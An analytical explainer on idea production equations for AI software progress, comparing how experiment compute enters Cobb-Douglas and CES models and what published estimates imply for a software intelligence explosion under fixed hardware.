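# Where experiment compute enters idea production equations for AI software

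## The idea production equation and what counts as experiment compute

In growth economics, an idea production equation relates how fast a technology improves to the research effort going into it and the level it has already reached. The economist Charles Jones introduced the commonly used form in 1995. Forecasters now apply it to AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given quantity of computer chips.

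AI systems may come to do all the work of AI researchers, and a company could then run very many of them at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better software can go back into research almost immediately, while better hardware has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. Research labor could therefore become abundant while the stock of chips barely grows. But AI research also needs chips, because an idea for a better training method is of little use until somebody has trained a model with it and measured the result. Whether a shortage of computing power ("compute") for such experiments would hold back a huge automated workforce depends on where experiments enter the idea production equation, and forecasters disagree about that.

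### Jones's equation

Applied to AI software, the equation reads:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·F^λ

A is software efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a unit of physical compute yields, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. F is research effort. θ is a constant that sets the units. The duplication exponent, λ, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1%; it lies below 1 when people working in parallel repeat each other's work. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast further proportional gains become harder to find as A goes up. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses:

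(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·F^λ

Suppose 100 researchers at a laboratory raise efficiency, A, by 10% a year, and λ and β are both 0.5. Hiring another 100 researchers raises growth to about 14%, not 20%, because some of their work is duplicated and 2^0.5 is about 1.41. If the laboratory instead stays at 100 researchers, growth falls to 5% a year by the time A has quadrupled, because the easy gains are gone and 4^(−0.5) is one half. Getting back to 10% would then take 400 researchers, so a fourfold rise in efficiency has also quadrupled the effort needed to sustain the original growth rate.

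The ratio λ/β measures this trade. Economists call it the returns to research, r. If A grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the second equation must also be constant, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of F. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of doublings of A that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort. In the example, r is 1. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

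The value of r varies widely between technologies. For the US economy as a whole, Jones finds that the data fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1, which makes r about one third. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by about 35% a year for decades, and by the end of the period that growth took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Jones converts this into a β of about 0.2, which makes r about 5.

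### When automated researchers supply the effort

Suppose for the moment that research needs nothing but thinking, so that F = L, where L stands for cognitive labour. Then let AI systems replace the human researchers. Their number depends on the compute available to run them and on how efficiently they use it:

L = A·(inference compute)/c

Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models, and c is the amount one automated researcher needs when A equals 1. When A doubles, each researcher needs half as much, and the same chips hold twice as many. Putting this L in place of F gives

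dA/dt = θ·(inference compute/c)^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, everything in front of the powers of A is a constant, which we can call k. The powers of A add up, so

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β), and the growth rate is k·A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ−β determines how the growth rate of A changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently r is above 1, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates even with no new hardware. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially.

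The earlier laboratory example shows why. When A quadruples, the laboratory goes from 100 automated researchers to 400. If λ and β are both 0.5, steady 10% growth requires exactly 400. If β is instead 0.25, so that r is 2, it requires only 200, and the 400 researchers raise growth to 14%. If β is 1, so that r is 0.5, the 400 researchers produce only 5% growth.

If r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/((λ−β)·g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. With λ at 0.5, β at 0.25 and g at 100% a year, this takes four years. If r is below 1, A keeps rising forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. For example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, A eventually grows with the square of time.

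Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the idea production equation without calculus. It starts with one AI system that writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of systems. If successive doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the first doubling requires 2 papers and each later one requires 1.5 times as many as the last, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers required less than doubles each time, so that it grows more slowly than the number of systems.

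No one expects software efficiency, A, to become infinite. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the same exponent, 1+λ−β, and then considers how long each round of improvement takes. AI systems must find an improvement, and developers must build it into the next system before that system can find more. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A can still grow faster than any exponential but cannot become infinite in finite time. Forethought adds that r must fall to zero as software approaches any physical limits. A "software intelligence explosion" is therefore best read as growth that keeps accelerating over a long range of A while hardware stays fixed.

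### Experiment, training and inference compute

The derivation included only the compute that runs automated researchers. AI companies use their chips in two other ways. They use training compute to build the models they release. They use experiment compute, K, to test research ideas, for example by training a small model with a new architecture, doing a series of runs of increasing size to see whether a gain persists, or rehearsing before an expensive final run.

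Companies rarely divide their budgets this way. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, OpenAI spent $3 billion in 2024 on "training", $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on "research" compute, the last spread over several years. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of its research and development compute spending, so most of the $3 billion cannot have been training in the narrow sense. Their figures for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%.

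Not all the rest is K, because it includes generating synthetic training data, which is inference, and training models that the companies never released. The shares are also measured in dollars. Denain and Wu note that chips tend to stand idle more during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

The same chip can do any of these jobs. Running and training a model both consist mainly of multiplying large matrices, and a company can switch a cluster from one to the other by loading a different program. Some work is hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, much of the training consists of running the model to produce those attempts. Forethought's estimate of the automated workforce relies on this interchangeability. A company that has just trained a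 frontier model can use the same chips to run it. In early 2025, that would have meant running hundreds of thousands of copies. Chan and colleagues now expect that a single developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's.

"Fixed experiment compute" is partly a laboratory's decision, because when total hardware is fixed, a chip running an automated researcher cannot also run experiments. Laboratories have started to shift the balance. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how much more valuable AI labour has become. It also reports finding no public data on what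 share of research budgets goes to inference, so an outsider cannot say how much K a laboratory has, or how much it would give up to run more researchers.

### Estimates that leave experiment compute out

Most published estimates of r treat people as the only input. The usual method divides growth in a field's efficiency by growth in the number of people working in it, or in the number of papers they publish. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this method to four kinds of software, using the number of authors to measure effort, and treats computer chess separately. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, later counted papers instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two of their results beside a new estimate. The intervals below cover 90% or 95%, depending on the source.

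| Field | Central r | Interval | Measure of effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | tests of proposed changes | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | authors | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | authors | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | authors | Epoch AI |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | – | authors | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | papers | Ho and Whitfill |
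| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, mainly cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | laboratory staff | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the intervals include 1. Taken at face value, these estimates make an explosion quite possible and a fizzle hard to rule out. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the range Ho and Whitfill found, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

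I would not take the numbers at face value, and neither does Epoch AI. It had only a single average growth rate for four of its five fields. Some of the rates also don't measure the efficiency of *running* AI systems, which the derivation above needs. The computer vision data measure the compute needed to train them, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples they need. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where it had a detailed record of both progress and effort. Chess is the only field where effort is measured by tests run on computers, which is closer to counting experiments than to counting people. It is also the only field with a central estimate below 1, though that may be a coincidence.

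The larger worry is that compute also grew while this progress took place. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the world's stock of AI chips grows roughly 3.3-fold a year. If some software gains came from the extra experiments those chips made possible, a method that credits every gain to people will overstate what more people could achieve alone. For this reason, Forethought lowers its best guess for r, which also allows for gains in capability, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware stays fixed. The size of that correction is a judgement. Cunningham and colleagues, who count staff and compute together as effort, get a return of about 1. Under a Cobb-Douglas form, the return would be lower if only labour could grow.

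Tadepalli's paper, from October 2026, is the most careful recent treatment of the case without experiments. It drops the assumption that AI can already do everything a researcher does. Research in the model consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can perform, and extra output on one task makes up poorly for a shortage on another. Progress therefore requires AI systems both to become cheaper to run on the tasks they can do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and to take over more of the tasks, which he calls capability. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

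The efficiency returns correspond to r. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 (both in logarithms) and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling that would keep growth steady. The estimate for capability returns is further above 1, at 3.45, though its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 simulations that draw every input from its plausible range, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. An explosion occurs in the 49% of draws where both exceed 1.

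The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The range for efficiency growth is very wide, with four sources giving rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The lowest estimate differs from the others because it leaves out improvements whose value depends on the scale of training.

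Tadepalli also omits experiment compute on purpose, despite describing it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. "Compute" in the model means only inference compute, because the paper asks when AI labour can substitute for human labour. The 49% result therefore assumes that experiments are never scarce.

### Three places for experiment compute

There are three main proposals for bringing K back in.

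- **An input alongside researchers.** Compute and cognitive labour jointly produce research effort, F = K^α·L^(1−α), or a more general function of the two whose ease of substitution Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate from the records of four AI laboratories.
- **A multiplier on ideas already found.** Researchers add to a stock of ideas B by thinking, and compute determines how much efficiency those ideas deliver, A = B·K^α, a possibility suggested by Epoch AI's observation that much measured progress may come from a few changes that gain value with scale.
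- **A minimum for each experiment.** An experiment teaches nothing useful below some size m, so a laboratory can run at most n = K/m of them at a time, however many researchers it has.

The evidence for the multiplier concerns training compute, the scale at which a finished idea is used, but the formula uses K instead. This substitution is justified only if the size of a laboratory's experiments limits which ideas it can find and use. For the minimum, much depends on whether m stays constant. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as ruling out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must do so.

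Two questions apply to each proposal: how much faster progress becomes when automated researchers arrive and K stays fixed, and whether progress then keeps accelerating. Progress can speed up at first without continuing to accelerate. Without experiment compute, a thousandfold increase in L multiplies the pace of progress by 1,000 if λ is 1 and by about 32 if λ is 0.5, because nothing in the equation limits how much research can run in parallel. β does not affect the size of this first jump, but progress keeps accelerating only if λ exceeds β. In an example from Forethought, r is only 0.7, so each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes severe.

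## Compute as an input alongside researchers

The most common way to bring experiment compute into the idea production equation is to make it a second ingredient of research effort:

F = K^α·L^(1−α)

This is a Cobb-Douglas form, which economists use for many kinds of production. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily research relies on compute. A 1% increase in a laboratory's experiment compute raises its research effort by α%, and a 1% increase in cognitive labour raises it by (1−α)%. Doubling both inputs doubles effort. When α = 0, compute drops out and the equation reduces to the labour-only version, F = L.

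### What extra researchers add when compute is fixed

Putting this F into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·K^(αλ)·L^((1−α)λ)

Suppose automation multiplies cognitive labour by N overnight and K stays fixed. Only the last factor changes, so progress speeds up by a factor of N^((1−α)λ). With λ at 1, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 32-fold if α is 0.5, and tenfold if α is two thirds. With λ at 0.5, the speedups fall to about 5.6-fold and 3.2-fold.

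Since L is proportional to A when automated researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, the labour term contributes a power of A, while K contributes only a constant:

growth rate of A = k·A^((1−α)λ−β)

The condition for an explosion therefore becomes

(1−α)·λ/β > 1

So the threshold that r has to exceed rises from 1 to 1/(1−α), which is 2 if α is one half and 3 if α is two thirds.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the same equation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to derive a rule for doubling times. Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−(1−α)λ). Their central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. This forecast is close to the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress, and a modest change in α is enough to move it across. If α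 were 0.67 and nothing else changed, each doubling would take about 4% longer than the one before.

They also calculate the initial jump if 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each system thinks 30 times as fast, so that cognitive labour rises 900-fold. The extra speed multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and the extra numbers multiply it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total of about 15. They reduce only the exponent on numbers to account for duplication, because thinking faster does not make a researcher repeat a colleague's work. Applying λ to all labour, as the equation above does, gives 900^0.3, or about 7.7. The effect of a thousandfold increase in labour therefore depends on how much of it comes from speed and how much from headcount.

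### Why there is no ceiling

In a Cobb-Douglas form, one more researcher adds (1−α)·(K/L)^α to research effort. With compute fixed, this amount shrinks as the number of researchers grows, but it never reaches zero. If α is two thirds, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the contribution of an additional researcher to a hundredth of what it was, but total effort still rises tenfold. A millionfold increase would raise total effort 100-fold. The form therefore has no speed ceiling, because enough labour could push the rate of progress past any given level.

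Thought can replace some compute, although a researcher with almost no compute can run almost no experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) list several ways to make this substitution in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*. Abundant AI programmers could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs and stop it once the answer is clear. They could redesign experiments to work at a smaller scale or to test several things at once. Work could also shift to subjects that need little compute, such as theory. For AI systems that match the best human programmers but not the best researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that smaller experiments would speed research up by a factor of 1.2 to 2, less waste by another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. They estimate the largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, from being able to concentrate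 all the chips on the most promising project, which helps once programming no longer holds that project up. Combining these factors, with a small deduction because copies of one AI share its blind spots, gives 5.8.

These guesses make the substitution concrete and show where the formula may stop working. A laboratory that wastes half its compute can at most double its output by eliminating waste. After that, the next thousand researchers need to find other savings, and the Cobb-Douglas form implies that they always will, at a predictable rate.

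Ho and Whitfill object to this kind of extrapolation. They point out that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, answers the reverse objection in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that under its formula infinite compute with a fixed number of researchers would also give infinite progress. METR replies that infinite compute really might speed progress up enormously, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period, so the formula's behaviour at infinity hardly matters.

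The second reply is reasonable for that forecast, in which compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. It is much less reassuring if K is fixed and labour rises a thousandfold, because the ratio of K to labour then falls outside the range where the formula might be a good approximation. A more general form, CES, keeps the two inputs but allows a shortage of compute to cap progress.

### Estimating α from research spending

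The value of α is easy to measure if laboratories spend their money well. A laboratory with a fixed budget should shift money between chips and salaries until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, an extra dollar of compute adds αF divided by total spending on compute, and an extra dollar of salaries adds (1−α)F divided by total salaries. Setting these equal gives

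spending on compute / spending on salaries = α/(1−α)

α is the share of the research budget that goes to compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill then count only research staff, add stock compensation, and include a broader set of research costs, which raises the share to about 75%. They set α to the midpoint, 0.67.

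With α in hand, they can estimate r from growth rates. They take three annual rates, expressed as natural logarithms:

- OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3, a factor of about 3.7 a year.
- Its staff grew by 0.85, a factor of about 2.3.
- Software efficiency grew by 1.1, a factor of about 3.

The calculation then runs as follows.

Growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15

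r = growth of A / growth of F = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.95

(1−α)·r = 0.33 × 0.95 ≈ 0.32

An explosion requires r to exceed 1. If researchers were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and progress would accelerate. Counting compute as one cause of past progress lowers r to 0.95, because research effort, measured this way, grew faster than the number of researchers. Holding compute fixed in the future also cuts r by a further two thirds, to about 0.32.

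Ho and Whitfill also divide their estimates based on published papers by three, which puts every central estimate below 1. The highest, for language models, falls from 1.89 to 0.63, though the top of its interval is still slightly above 1. This shortcut is correct if the number of papers reflects people and compute together. If it reflects only people, dividing by three corrects too little because it skips the first of the two corrections.

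### How far to trust the spending share

The method assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If a laboratory cannot get all the chips it would pay for, its spending understates the value of compute, and the true α is higher than 0.67. The true α is lower than 0.67 if a laboratory buys chips before it needs them or cannot find enough good researchers to hire.

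The capital share also depends on whose spending is counted. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) applies the same reasoning to American research and development organisations, treating all non-payroll spending as the share of capital, and gets an α of about 0.20. Most of these organisations are not AI laboratories, so the OpenAI figure is more relevant here, but it describes one company in one year. It also depends on which spending is classed as research compute. On Denain and Wu's figures, about $2.5 billion of OpenAI's "training" budget did not go into released models. Counting all of that as research compute, which is too generous, would raise the simple 59% share to 83%.

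A Cobb-Douglas form also predicts that the spending share stays constant over time, whatever happens to the price of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. If spending on research compute tripled each year and staff grew 2.3-fold, pay per employee would have to rise by about 30% a year to keep the share constant. That is possible when companies are bidding fiercely for researchers. But the spending figures include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show whether the research share has changed.

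The growth rates are also flawed because they leave out research done elsewhere that benefits OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of research effort and raise r. The effect would have to be very large to change the conclusion. With α at 0.67, an explosion requires research effort to have grown by no more than about 1.4-fold a year, but in their calculation it grew 3.2-fold.

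A more serious challenge concerns the link between A and L. Ho and Whitfill measure training efficiency and assume that doubling it doubles the effective number of automated researchers. But better training also makes each AI system more capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of the number of researchers. This would double the final figure to 0.64, still below 1.

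### Asking researchers what they would lose

Another approach is to ask how much slower research would go with less compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that people working on AI capabilities would progress about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted. If the rate of progress is proportional to K^α, then 10^α = 2.5 and α is about 0.4.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar number from informal polls. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 0.6 times their current speed with 10% of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect frontier research to depend more on compute than safety research does, so they lower this to 0.4. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute, they estimate a speed of 0.22 times the current one. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour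 of thinking, so overall progress is 30 × 0.22, or roughly seven times as fast. Seven is about 30^0.57, so α is about 0.43.

So 0.43 is largely the forecasters' judgement. The raw median of 0.6 corresponds to an α of only 0.22. The same six people thought that ten times as much compute would speed them up by a factor of 1.18, which implies an even lower α of 0.07. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median speedup was between 1.2 and 2, towards the upper end, which implies an α between 0.08 and 0.30.

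The two answers from the group of six are hard to reconcile with a Cobb-Douglas form, under which a tenfold cut and a tenfold increase in compute would have effects of the same proportional size. If losing compute hurts much more than gaining it helps, α rises as compute becomes scarce. That would hold back an automated workforce, which would have far less compute per researcher than people have today. However, six answers ranging from 0.2 to 1 are weak evidence.

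Researchers also know much more about small changes in compute than large ones. Someone who has competed for chips inside a laboratory may have a good sense of what a 20% cut would mean, and perhaps a cut to a tenth, but hardly anyone has experienced a cut to a thousandth. The polls also ask individuals about their own projects. A person who loses compute can switch to a project that needs less, while a whole laboratory may have to give up its compute-intensive projects permanently.

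Part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.67 may come from definitions. In the equation used here, progress varies with K^(αλ), so a 2.5-fold slowdown implies that αλ is 0.4, which equals α only if λ is 1. Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* forecasters measure labour by speed of work rather than headcount, which makes a λ of 1 natural. But if λ is 0.6 and duplication wastes compute as well as labour, the same slowdown implies an α of about 0.66, almost exactly the spending share.

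### An early estimate from published models

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimate α from data on published models rather than from budgets or opinions. They collected 151 deep learning models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 on two computer vision tasks, and compared each model's performance with the compute it used and its authors' skill, inferred from publication records. They estimate that α is between 0.29 and 0.44, and that compute substitutes for researchers about as easily as in a Cobb-Douglas form. However, their data cover the compute used for the published models, not for the experiments that preceded them. Some of the benefit they measure may therefore come from training a larger model, which is not an improvement in A.

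### What the estimates imply

The table applies Ho and Whitfill's growth rates to each value of α, recalculating r in each row because r depends on α. The third column gives upper limits on how much a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress, because it assumes λ is 1.

| Source | α | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | (1−α)·r | Basis for α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | 250 | 0.94 | spending, all US research organisations |
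| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.29–0.44 | 135–48 | 0.80–0.59 | published vision models |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 63 | 0.64 | guess about losing compute |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 0.43 | 51 | 0.60 | adjusted poll |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.50 | 32 | 0.51 | assumption |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 | 10 | 0.32 | spending, OpenAI |
| METR | 0.65–0.88 | 11–2 | 0.34–0.11 | informed guess |

No row reaches 1. With these growth rates, an explosion requires α to be below about 0.16. The threshold is higher if staff grew more slowly, because each researcher then accounts for more of the past progress. If OpenAI's workforce grew 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, the threshold would be about 0.33, and the lowest estimates of α fall below that. Greenblatt's inputs are also more favourable to an explosion. He assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, labour 1.6-fold after an allowance for duplication,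 and algorithmic efficiency three- to fourfold. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the result is 0.90, and if it grows fourfold, the result is 0.99. He gives a software explosion roughly even odds.

Davidson and Houlden get 1.2 for the same quantity, against 0.51 in the table. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it because better training makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.2 for other reasons. The cut from 4 to 3 is surprisingly small, because with α at 0.5 their own equation implies a cut of at least half, which would leave about 0.8 after their remaining steps. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that growth in compute has not let laboratories run more of them.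 If so, past growth in K contributed less than the Cobb-Douglas form implies, which is a reason to doubt the form itself as well as the value of α.

The exact value of α matters much less when compute keeps growing than when hardware is fixed. METR varies labour's share of research between 0.12 and 0.35 and finds only a modest effect on when AI will automate 99% of AI research, because labour and compute both increase quickly in its forecast.

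### When compute is the only input

At α = 1, labour disappears from the equation:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·K^λ

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this version. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies progress by N^0 = 1, so abundant automated researchers bring neither an initial jump nor any acceleration, however large r is.

The paper's subject is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on the product of software efficiency and training compute, raised to some power γ. Its growth rate is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and of training compute. With compute as the only research input, A eventually grows at r times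 the growth rate of K. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ·(1+r)·g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. They estimate γ at 0.454. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.95, the multiplier on g is about 0.89, which fits their observation that OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

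Under OpenAI's spending projections, growth slows from about 2028. Applying the rule to these projections moves the predicted arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the predicted delay is seven years. Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 show no such slowdown yet.

None of this is evidence that α is 1. Whitfill and colleagues assume it because they find it plausible and it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software explosion from the start. The steady growth of compute and time horizons cannot test the assumption either, because if the workforce also grew steadily, the same straight lines would appear at any α. Their experiment with two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, compares models of different sizes built with the same algorithms, so it does not show what produces better algorithms.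 It does support a constant γ, with some levelling off at the top.

An appendix covers how much changes when human researchers are added back in. Its formula for research effort uses α as the exponent on labour, the reverse of the notation here, and it cites Ho and Whitfill for a value of 0.67. But Ho and Whitfill give 0.67 as the exponent on compute, which they calculate as the share of research spending that goes to chips, so the exponent on labour should be 0.33.

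The slip hardly affects the appendix's conclusion that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute grows as fast as the time horizon has, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year, the cut is about 42% with 0.67 on labour and 46% with 0.67 on compute. The slip matters much more for a software explosion, since with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, putting 0.67 on labour would raise (1−α)·r from 0.32 to about 0.74.

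## Compute as a ceiling on what extra researchers can add

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that enough cognitive labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists have a more general formula that leaves this open. They call it CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α is still the weight on compute. The new parameter, ρ, measures how well one input replaces the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. A laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost then raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are good substitutes. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and each input is of limited use without the other.

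Cobb-Douglas is the case between them, at σ = 1 and ρ = 0. Putting ρ = 0 straight into the formula would mean dividing by zero, but the formula has a limit there. For small ρ, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln K, and L^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln L. The logarithm of the bracket is then close to ρ·[α·ln K + (1−α)·ln L]. Dividing by ρ gives

ln F = α·ln K + (1−α)·ln L

which is the same as F = K^α·L^(1−α).

When ρ = −1, the formula becomes 1/F = α/K + (1−α)/L. For example, if a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed, because the waiting time stays the same.

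### How high the ceiling is

When ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L grows. With unlimited labour it vanishes, and only the compute term is left:

maximum F = α^(1/ρ)·K

If we choose units so that K and L both equal 1 today, F also equals 1 today. The pace of progress varies with F^λ, so unlimited labour multiplies the pace by α^(λ/ρ), which is the speed ceiling. With equal weights and λ = 1, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4.

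Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses equal weights throughout. The table also uses equal weights, except in the last column, and keeps λ at 1.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling | Ceiling if α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none | none |
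| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 55 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 | 14 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 7.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The last column suggests that α is important, though Forethought treats it as the less important parameter. At ρ = −0.2, raising α from 0.5 (equal weights) to 0.67, the share of OpenAI's research budget that Ho and Whitfill assign to compute, cuts the ceiling from 32 to about 7. Duplicated work also lowers the ceiling, from 32 to 5.7 with equal weights and λ = 0.5.

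### Whether progress keeps accelerating

A ceiling on research effort also changes the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu work out the condition for each range of σ, again with L growing in proportion to A on a fixed stock of chips:

- **σ above 1: λ must exceed β.** As L grows, the labour term swamps the compute term and F becomes proportional to L. Compute stops mattering, and the condition is the one for research that needs only thought.
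- **σ equal to 1: (1−α)·λ must exceed β.** This is the Cobb-Douglas condition from the previous section.
- **σ below 1: β must be negative.** F cannot pass its ceiling, so the growth rate of A ends up as k·A^(−β). That rises only if each improvement makes further proportional gains easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. The outcome therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and their estimates fall on both sides, depending on how they measure the compute input.

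These conditions describe what happens as A grows without limit. Over a shorter range, progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues stress. The equation shows when this happens. A 1% increase in labour raises F by s%, where

s = (1−α)·L^ρ / [α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]

and progress accelerates as long as s·λ is greater than β, or r is greater than 1/s. With equal weights, s starts at one half, so r has to exceed 2. If ρ is −0.2, the threshold rises to 2.6 once labour has grown tenfold and to 5 once it has grown a thousandfold.

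Davidson and Houlden's central values make r equal to 2.4, just enough for continued acceleration under Cobb-Douglas. With ρ at −0.2, acceleration ends after labour has grown about fivefold. A sudden thousandfold increase in labour would still make progress much faster, but the pace would immediately start to fall unless r were above 5, which is higher than any of the central estimates for software. Even a mildly negative ρ is therefore a serious obstacle to an explosion, but much less of an obstacle to a large initial speed-up.

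### The argument from manufacturing

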